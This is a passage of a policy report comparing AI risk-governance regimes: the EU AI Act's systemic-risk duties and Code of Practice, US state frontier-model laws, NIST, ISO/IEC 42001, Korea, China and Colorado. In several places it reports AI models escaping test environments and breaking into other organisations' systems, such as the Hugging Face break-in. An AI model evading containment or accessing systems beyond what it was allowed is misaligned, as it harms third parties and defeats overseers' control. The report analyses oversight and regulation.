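Developers can estimate the computing power before training starts. A common approximation is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold but well under California's 10²⁶.

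Computing power is a rough measure of danger, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get similar abilities with much less computation. It is still a reasonable way to decide who has to start looking for risks, because developers know the figure in advance, while capabilities become clear only after training, when some of the risks already exist. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold or learning that they will, PPC Land reports. They can argue that their model is an exception.

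RGPD's *Article 55* lists the additional duties. Providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article does not specify test scores or a maximum level of risk.

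### The Code of Practice, step by step

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details how these duties apply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk.

A company starts by writing a safety and security framework that explains how it will assess and reduce risks, when during development it will run extra tests, and who is responsible. The company also estimates when it will build a model more dangerous than any it has now. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

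The company then identifies the risks. It must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for others through a structured process and writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

To analyse the risks, the company gathers outside information such as incident reports, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. Some of the testing has to be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody thought to look for. The estimates are hard to compare between companies because they can be either numbers or words such as "moderate".

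Next, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It adds a safety margin because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail.

Suppose a developer's highest tier for cyberattacks begins when a model can complete half of a set of simulated break-ins, and its model completes 16 out of 40, or 40%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 55%, and better tools might raise it further. If the developer used a margin of 15 percentage points, it would treat the tier as reached at 35%, so this model would be included. Without a margin, it would conclude that the model was safely below the tier.

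If the risk isn't acceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment before going ahead. It might filter the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, or restrict access to vetted customers. Security measures protect the model's weights from thieves, insiders and the model itself. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, so the exemption will cover more models as open ones improve.

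Before release, the company sends the AI Office a model report. The company must justify why the risks are acceptable, name the conditions under which that justification would fail, and include all relevant test results, along with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples let an official see whether a low score came from a model that couldn't do the task or from a badly designed test. Independent evaluators must normally take part in the testing, but a company can go without them if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the company searched and found nobody qualified.

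After release, the company still has to revise the report when something materially undermines its justification, such as a serious incident, a near miss or new tools that make the model more capable. It normally revises the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, and it reviews the whole framework at least once a year.

The Code is more specific, especially about testing and evidence, than Article 9 is for high-risk systems. Its suggested structure also bars the executive who monitors systemic risk from running research or product development, which Article 17 does not do. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because companies publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

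### Who has signed?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter applies to a small number of developers, so it probably doesn't apply to most of the 21. In 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu gave OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the chapter covered.

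Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer is on the list. These companies have the same legal duties as signatories for any models they supply in the EU, but must show compliance another way. Signing doesn't prove compliance, since only following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of it. The European Parliament found that the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026.

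### What has the AI Office done with its powers?

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began in August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the Omnibus did not change this date, and that models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses a company's practices and asks for improvements. If these aren't enough, the European Commission can demand information or access to the model, require safeguards, fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and have the model restricted or recalled.

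The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that these questions concerned protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

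The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and similar incidents at Anthropic, put more pressure on the office. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Citing that report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen has confirmed that requests were sent but has not named the companies.

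The office doesn't appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model as of early December 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so this is weak evidence of leniency. But the requests show that it's willing to go beyond dialogue. They also cover what a company's public summary would leave out, such as whether a model can escape its test environment.

### California, New York and Illinois

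The American state laws apply to fewer developers and rely more on publication. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and secures unreleased weights. When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a report with summaries of its risk assessments. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

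New York's RAISE Act mostly follows California's approach. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text dropped that ban, so a company in either state can publish a weak framework, follow it exactly and comply.

| | EU: Article 55 and the Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training threshold** | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
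| **Company size** | No minimum | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Revenue above $500 million |
| **Framework** | Full text to the AI Office; public summary if necessary | Published, with redactions allowed | Published, with redactions allowed |
| **Outside check** | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Not required | Not required |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

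A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion in the EU, but $1 million for a single violation in California. The published framework may be a bigger deterrent there than the fine, because journalists, investors and employees can compare it with what the company does.

Illinois's SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, is similar and, like New York's law, takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no other state requires. An auditor could find that a company skipped a test its framework had promised, which an outsider reading the published documents might never learn. The audits will be less useful if auditors only compare each company with its own framework, because nobody would check whether the framework was good enough. Federal pressure on state AI laws could weaken all three state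 laws before the first audit.

### NIST's voluntary counterpart

NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, among them false statements presented as fact, leaks of personal data, harmful bias, help with weapons, and faults in components from other suppliers. It suggests actions for each risk, more than 200 in total, and links them to the framework's numbered subcategories.

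It has no computing threshold and applies to deployers as well as developers, so it is useful to companies that Article 55 and SB 53 don't cover. The software company could use it to check how often the language model invents an income figure when part of a bank statement is illegible. Following it is voluntary, although Texas gives companies a legal incentive to do so.

The profile is weaker on the most capable models. NIST limited it to risks that already had evidence behind them in mid-2024 and left out those it considered speculative, so loss of control isn't among the 12 risks it covers. Since then, models from several companies have escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. As of early December 2026, NIST doesn't appear to have revised the profile. A revision might not fill this gap, because the White House's instructions to NIST concern other subjects,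 including misinformation and climate change, which the profile covers as risks to information integrity and to the environment.

### What happens when a developer changes its own limits?

Under both the Code and SB 53, the developer sets the thresholds at which its model counts as too dangerous, and can change them. Companies had been voluntarily writing frameworks with such thresholds since 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back a model if the model's capabilities grew faster than the safety measures the company had committed to.

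In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. It also said that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that a single company couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards without government help. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports.

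On 18 November 2026, signatories to a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision as evidence. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They range from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they presumably don't all object to the same thing.

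Anthropic's description of the race is reasonable, since a pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals caught up within months. But a promise to pause matters only when a company has reasons to keep going, and competition is the main one. Every developer can make Anthropic's argument about its rivals. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 already allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies have such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their limits.

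The most consistent response to Anthropic's argument is a pause that binds everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September, and Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. The Commission replied that the EU already had what it needed to enforce safeguards. Until governments or companies agree on a pause, though, the February change lets Anthropic continue in a situation where its old policy would have required it to stop.

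The law limits such changes only a little. The Code allows a signatory to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, so Anthropic still has a form of the pause commitment in Europe, though it writes the criteria itself. If it changes its framework, it must explain how and why in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so it can withdraw a promise from its voluntary policy without necessarily changing the framework that California law requires it to follow.

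Developers need to be able to revise their thresholds. A test that seemed alarming in 2024 may turn out to measure something harmless, and a fixed threshold could force a company to spend its effort on the wrong risk. But a company could also revise a threshold only because its newest model is about to cross it. Article 9 addresses a similar problem for high-risk systems by requiring providers to define their metrics before testing.

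Regulators could adopt that rule. A developer could loosen a threshold for future models, but a model already in training would have to meet the old one unless an outside evaluator agreed that it was mistaken. A company could still set weak limits at the start. To address that, the AI Office could publish reference tiers for the four compulsory risks and ask companies to justify any departure from them. The office receives every signatory's framework and test results, so it can spot unusually lax limits more easily than any single company can.

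### Which rules reach a model before release?

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it. The nonprofit considers automated AI research one of the most consequential internal uses. An internally deployed model may have access to the company's code and computers and to the training of successor models, often before the company has finished the safeguards it plans for customers.

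Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test.

Whether the AI Act covers a model used only inside the company is disputed. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (text reproduced in Osborne Clarke, 2026). IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Read literally, the Act attaches no duties to a model that never leaves the company.

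There are also good arguments that the Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development, not just its release or use. The Commission told Soares that the duties last from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Under Recital 97, the rules should not apply to a provider's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But a model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial chatbot might well be essential to that product. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) finds four routes by which the Act could apply, and treats the exception for scientific research as an especially complex objection.

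A company's duties during training and internal use depend largely on whether it later releases the model. If it does, those duties apply under the Commission's lifecycle reading. Under the Code, they include lighter tests at set points, though the full assessment may come only shortly before release. If the company never releases the model, or abandons it after an accident, the duties are much less certain. Oddly, a company could therefore have fewer legal duties for a model too dangerous to sell than for a safer one.

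The uncertainty extends to incident reporting. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts don't agree on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model is released. Recalling a model is of little use if nobody outside the company has it. An order to keep the model off the internet until the company fixes its test environment would be more useful. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin has suggested restrictions of this kind.

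California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. The law applies to a developer once it begins training a large enough model, even if it never sells the model. The developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. But its public report on a new model is due only when it makes the model available to others.

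NIST's framework covers every stage of the lifecycle, including internal use, but it is voluntary. The EU could remove most of the doubt by tying the duties in Article 55 to the start of a large training run, as California does. The Commission already reads the Act roughly this way, but a developer facing a fine could challenge that reading in the Court of Justice, so it would be safer for legislators to write the rule into the Act before that happens.

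## How far do the frameworks agree?

The AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 mostly agree on what work an organisation should do, but agree much less on who must do it and how good the result has to be. The usual evidence of agreement is a crosswalk, or matching table, which can overstate how closely the frameworks agree.

### How a crosswalk is made

A crosswalk breaks one framework, the base, into single requirements and compares each with passages on the same subject in another framework. NIST used its own framework as the base for its crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001. The crosswalk lists all 72 of NIST's subcategories beside matching passages from the final draft of the ISO standard, and every subcategory has at least one match.

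NIST doesn't rate how close the matches are. Map 1.5, on deciding and documenting risk tolerance, has only one match, an opening clause on planning for risk. Measure 2.1, on documenting test sets and metrics, has four, including a passage about communicating incidents. The table also has small errors, such as labeling passage B.2.2 "AI policy" in some rows and "Customers" in another. A careful reader will notice the inconsistency, but compliance software might copy it.

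Many of the matches are to the standard's Annex B, which gives guidance on how to carry out the controls. NIST's subcategory on evaluating fairness and bias matches only Annex B. A company could therefore meet the ISO requirements without testing its scoring tool on group B in the way the subcategory suggests.

The table also shows where to look in the ISO standard for each NIST outcome, but not the reverse, so an ISO requirement with no NIST counterpart wouldn't get a row. In 2024, NIST published a stricter method for mapping cybersecurity and privacy documents, which requires the author to state whether two requirements are equal, overlap or are unrelated, or whether one contains the other. The ISO crosswalk has no such labels.

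### One duty in three texts

Ongoing monitoring is a good test of how far the frameworks agree because all three require or recommend it. NIST matches Measure 2.4, on monitoring a system in production, to ISO clause 9.1 and to guidance on operation and event logs. NIST also matches Manage 4.1, on carrying out the monitoring plan, to the ISO clause on internal audits and to guidance on operation, outside reports and customers. The table below adds Article 72 of the AI Act.

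| | AI Act, Article 72 | NIST, Measure 2.4 and Manage 4.1 | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 9.1 and related guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who monitors | The provider of a high-risk system | Any organisation that adopts the framework | The organisation that runs the management system |
| What it checks | Performance over the system's lifetime, including interaction with other AI systems where relevant | How the system and its components work and behave in production | Whatever the organisation decides it needs to measure |
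| What it compares the results with | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | The intended use and the organisation's risk tolerance | The organisation's own criteria and objectives |
| People affected by the system | No appeal channel | Appeals and overrides are part of the plan | A way to report harmful effects |
| If nobody does it | Orders and fines | No penalty | The auditor can record a failure |

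The frameworks agree that someone should collect data after release, keep a record and act on the findings. A company that does this for one framework has done much of the work for the others.

Article 72 requires monitoring against a legal standard, which the matching NIST text lacks. ISO clause 9.1 also lacks one, and it lets the company choose what to measure. Matching Article 72 to NIST and then NIST to ISO would therefore link a duty to check legal compliance with a duty to check whatever the company thought important.

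NIST also matches the appeals in Manage 4.1 to guidance on external reporting, which does not require appeals. A bank could follow that guidance by letting the woman in group B report a bad decision, even if the bank never reconsidered it.

### What Dhiman's comparison adds

Dhiman's comparison, from August 2026, is more careful than most crosswalks because it treats some differences as impossible to map. It sorts the contents of the three frameworks into eight shared domains:

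- accountability and organisational governance
- risk and impact assessment
- data governance and quality
- transparency, documentation and records
- human oversight
- robustness, accuracy and security
- monitoring after release
- suppliers, other third parties and general-purpose models

Dhiman finds that the frameworks differ mainly in their legal force, what they regulate and how they determine risk. The AI Act covers systems and the companies that supply or use them, NIST covers the work of managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation. One ISO control may therefore relate to several articles of the Act without fully satisfying any of them. To determine risk, the Act relies on a list of uses, while the other two rely on an assessment in context. Dhiman recommends recording the result under each framework separately, so that a low internal risk score can't replace the legal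 finding that a credit-scoring tool is high-risk.

The eight domains are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Dhiman drew them up from the three texts, so each text was bound to fit, and broad headings can hide large differences. The monitoring domain, for example, groups the Act's rules on serious incidents with NIST's manage function and ISO clauses 9 and 10, but only the Act requires a report to a public authority within a fixed number of days.

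The study is also conceptual. Dhiman, its only author, analysed documents and worked through two invented examples, one of them a credit-scoring system, but did not test the scheme in any organisation. As future work, Dhiman proposes applying the scheme to a set of real systems and comparing the duplicated controls and gaps found with those in a company that runs separate programmes. The claim that one programme saves work is plausible, but no one has yet measured the saving.

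### Can one compliance programme serve all three?

A company can use one programme for most of the work that the three frameworks require, but it can't use that programme to reach a single verdict on whether it complies. Dhiman's version has four steps: the company lists its AI systems and records the legal class of each, writes a common set of controls for each class, decides what evidence will show that the controls work, and updates everything as the systems and the law change.

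The test that found a 12% wrongful refusal rate in group B can serve all three frameworks. The software company can put the signed report in its EU technical documentation, use it for NIST's Measure 2.11 and show it to an ISO auditor. But it has to judge the result separately under each framework, because each has its own basis for deciding whether 12% is acceptable.

For some tasks, a company can adopt the strictest rule. For example, it could keep all its test reports for ten years, as the AI Act requires, even though NIST sets no period. But if it also kept all its test data for future auditors, it would break the Act's rule on deleting sensitive data after correcting a bias.

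The programme also needs a section for the EU duties that have no equivalent in the other two frameworks: the conformity assessment, the declaration, the CE marking, registration and reports of serious incidents. It makes sense for a company that sells in Europe to start with these legal duties and add the voluntary frameworks where they help. If it starts with a certificate instead, it may find late in development that the tool itself doesn't meet the Act's requirements.

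### Why a certificate doesn't prove compliance

Dhiman calls treating a certificate as proof of legal compliance "a category error with liability consequences". For example, a software company with a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could still sell a scoring tool that keeps no usable logs, in breach of Article 12 of the AI Act.

NIST alignment is even weaker evidence, because NIST issues no certificates and a company can call itself aligned after choosing the subcategories it likes. Either framework can still be useful in a dispute with an authority, because the Act requires authorities to consider a company's technical and organisational measures when they set a fine. A certificate backed by good records could help to show that the company took its duties seriously.

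Harmonised standards have a different legal effect. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them, and officials attend the meetings as observers but don't draft the text. The Commission then checks each finished standard against the Act and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, stressed in 2024 that this presumption depends on publication in the Official Journal.

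An authority can rebut the presumption by proving that a system breaks the law. Providers may also show compliance without following the standard. But following it is usually safer, because a provider that doesn't has to argue from the Act's general wording what "appropriate" accuracy means for its tool.

### The first harmonised standard, and the missing ones

In May 2023 the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, and they missed that too, according to the European Parliament.

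The first standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, but the standard had no special legal effect then. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, on 14 October according to Digital Policy Alert. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later.

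EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. If the software company follows the standard, authorities should presume that it has suitable procedures for testing, data, changes and incidents. This presumption doesn't extend to the tool's accuracy, its logs or its treatment of group B, because those subjects are meant to be covered by separate standards, which were still in development in October. A company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 system can probably reuse many of its procedures, but it has to check them against EN 18286.

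The high-risk duties for listed uses begin in December 2027 even if the other standards are late. If they are late, the Commission could issue its own common specifications, which create the same presumption of compliance. The European Union has also told the Commission to request standards that let manufacturers show compliance with the AI Act and product-safety law together, which adds to the standards bodies' work.

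Once a standard is in place, the people who wrote it have a lot of influence over what the law means in practice. If the Commission cited the draft standard on risk management unchanged, even a provider with a lenient limit for wrongful refusals could benefit from the presumption of conformity. The Commission's last good opportunity to insist on stricter content is therefore when it decides whether to cite the standard.

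Outsiders have trouble following how these texts develop. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process and about the Commission's review of the results. In November 2026 she asked the Commission to ensure the process becomes more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness would be especially valuable in setting limits on acceptable risk, because the people who bear that risk rarely sit on standards committees.

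### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its rules for "high-impact" AI, whose listed uses include loan screening, resemble the EU's rules for high-risk systems. Companies that supply such AI, or offer services that use it, must have a risk management plan, arrange human supervision, protect users and keep records of what they did. They must also be ready to explain the main criteria behind a result, as far as technically possible.

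The law therefore contains the first two shared elements, a risk process and written evidence. The third, duties after release, is clearest for the largest models. Developers who use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model must manage risks throughout its lifecycle, monitor safety incidents and report the results of both to the science ministry. For high-impact systems, duties after release follow mainly from the requirement to operate the risk plan and protect users. The law has no detailed equivalent of the EU's monitoring plan.

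The Korean law also deals much more with industry. Large parts of it cover data centres, research, training data and support for small companies, and it doesn't ban any uses of AI. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A lender without a risk plan would normally face an order to correct the problem first, and a fine only if it ignored the order. The written duties look similar to the EU's, but a company that neglects them risks far less than it would in the EU.

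### China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is voluntary guidance, so NIST's framework is its closest counterpart. A national cybersecurity standards committee published the Chinese framework in September 2025 under the direction of the country's internet regulator. It divides risks into those within the technology, those from its use, and wider effects on society, and matches them with technical and organisational measures.

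The framework recommends testing and risk assessment through the lifecycle, monitoring during operation, and sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents. It also proposes five levels of risk, based on how capable a system is and where and how widely people use it. A scoring tool that handles 100,000 applications could therefore rate as higher risk than an identical one that handles 500, whereas Annex III of the AI Act treats both alike. Documentation is the weakest of the three shared elements, because the framework calls for test reports and traceability but nothing as detailed as the EU's Annex IV.

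The frameworks differ more in their aims than in their methods. The Chinese framework covers familiar problems such as bias, privacy and loss of human control, but it also treats threats to political security and social stability as AI risks. China's binding rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and some providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A crosswalk that compared only procedures would miss this difference in aims, because a Chinese company and a European one could both run a risk process, document it and monitor the results, even if the Chinese company was looking for content the state objects to and the European one for violations of the right to free expression.

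### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first comprehensive AI law passed by a US state, and it came closer to the shared approach than any other law in the country. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year and after substantial changes.

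Colorado's 2024 law gave the voluntary frameworks legal weight. A company's risk management programme had to be reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something comparable. A company that found and fixed a violation could also defend itself in court by showing that it followed one of these frameworks. For a Colorado lender, an ISO certificate would have been useful evidence in a lawsuit as well as a way to reassure customers.

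Polis criticised the law's "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and he later set up a working group to revise it. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Companies kept pressing for changes, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the law. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the court considered the request, and the court made that agreement binding. On 14 May 2026, before any of the law's duties had taken effect, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which both chambers had passed by overwhelming majorities.

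Colorado's new AI law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, including those on loans, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Yearly and after substantial changes | Dropped |
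| Duty of care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped, though other discrimination laws still apply |
| NIST or ISO alignment | Helped to show compliance and supported a defence | No longer has this role |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Required | Kept, including known limitations and instructions for monitoring |
| Notice to the people affected | Required | Kept, with an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
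| Human review of adverse decisions | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |

Under the new law, refused applicants can ask for a human review, a right that Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't give them. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must look at the main evidence and must not simply defer to the tool's output.

But reviews of individual cases can't reveal a gap between groups. Under the 2024 law, the lender should have looked for one in its yearly assessment. The new law requires developers to disclose "known limitations" but not to search for unknown ones. A developer that never tests its tool on group B has less to disclose than a competitor that does, so dropping the risk assessment also weakens the documentation that remains.

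Enforcement is also mild, because only the attorney general can bring a case under the law, and until 2030 he or she must usually give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

### Federal efforts to limit state laws

Colorado acted while the federal government was trying to restrict state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in which he criticised Colorado's law by name. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration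 considers too burdensome.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court can override one, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed a general ban on state AI laws as of early December 2026. The order can still change what states do, because defending a law in court is expensive and a legislature may prefer to narrow the law before it is challenged.

The federal campaign extends to a Minnesota law that bans AI tools that generate fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department supported the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed. The judge relied mainly on the company's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*), so the ruling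 is weak evidence about whether such laws are constitutional. The EU adopted a similar ban the same summer, so even a rule with support on both sides of the Atlantic may be challenged in the United States.

### How durable is the shared approach?

Colorado's reversal shows that a legislature can give legal weight to NIST and ISO and take it away again within two years. But it is only one case, and its cause is unclear. The governor disliked the first law, companies lobbied against it, xAI sued and the White House attacked it, and nobody can say which of these was decisive. The case also can't show whether risk management programmes work, because no company ever had to run one under the 2024 law.

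Another weakness of legal references to NIST is that their content can change without a vote in the state. The Texas defence, for example, refers to the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile, so its conditions will change if NIST rewrites the profile to suit the White House. A state that wants to keep the present content should refer to a dated version and update the reference deliberately.

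Several governments have nevertheless kept or adopted legal requirements for managing AI risk. EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties and simplified some of the paperwork, but they kept the risk management system in Article 9. South Korea's law is in force. California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws requiring the largest developers of frontier models to write risk frameworks and report incidents. In Colorado, however, such requirements are losing legal force for everyday decisions about loans and jobs.

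The methods will probably outlast any one of these laws, since a company that sells scoring tools in Europe will need a risk process by December 2027 and has little reason to run a worse one for its American customers. A Colorado lender that builds its own tool and uses it only in Colorado won't face the European requirement. From January it will have to explain its refusals, but SB 26-189 won't require it to check whether they affect one group more than others.

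## Does this kind of governance reduce harm, and at what cost?

For a governance framework to reduce harm, organisations have to adopt it, do what it calls for and improve their AI systems as a result. Several surveys have measured adoption, and auditors in a few places have checked whether organisations carry out their duties. Nobody appears to have measured whether these frameworks reduce harm.

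The software company adopts a framework when it approves a policy of testing every version of its credit-scoring tool on group B. It carries out the policy when someone runs the tests. Harm decreases only if the company acts on the results and the tool refuses fewer creditworthy people. A survey that covers only policies can't show whether anyone ran the tests or whether harm decreased.

### What NIST says about its own framework

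*Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a short chapter of NIST's framework, lists evaluations of the framework among "future NIST activities" and encourages organisations to check periodically whether they manage risk better than before. It names nine benefits that users can expect, such as explicit go/no-go decisions, better information sharing and more capacity for testing. All nine concern how an organisation works, so a bank could gain every one of them and still turn away as many creditworthy people as before.

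NIST also planned case studies of how single organisations or sectors used the framework, including the time and resources it took and how effective it was. These would help a company plan the work, but they couldn't establish an effect without a comparison to similar organisations that didn't use the framework. As of early December 2026, NIST doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of the framework's effect on harm, so it is probably revising version 1.0 without one.

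### How many organisations have adopted a framework?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a survey, run with McKinsey, on what influences companies' decisions about responsible AI. The EU's data-protection law influenced 60% of organisations, compared with 43% for the EU AI Act, 36% for ISO/IEC 42001 and 33% for NIST's framework. The share of organisations without any responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in a year.

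Influence is a weak measure of adoption because it counts a company that borrowed a few ideas from an ISO standard as well as one that holds a certificate. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes what appears to be the same survey. About 500 organisations answered between December 2025 and January 2026, through people who were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in it. These people know the subject well, but many were judging their own work, and organisations without such staff were unlikely to take part. No responses came from China.

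An older survey, reported in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, which could mean anything from a first meeting to a full programme. More than 670 people in 45 countries answered the survey in spring 2024. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published the report with Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. The most common difficulty in reporting on AI governance was a lack of tangible metrics, at 61%.

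Certificates would be a better measure because an outside body must issue them. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary of the official count, lists 96,709 certificates for the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001. The summary covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. Without a count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, it's hard to know how many of the 36% influenced by that standard have ever had an audit.

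### Do they carry it out?

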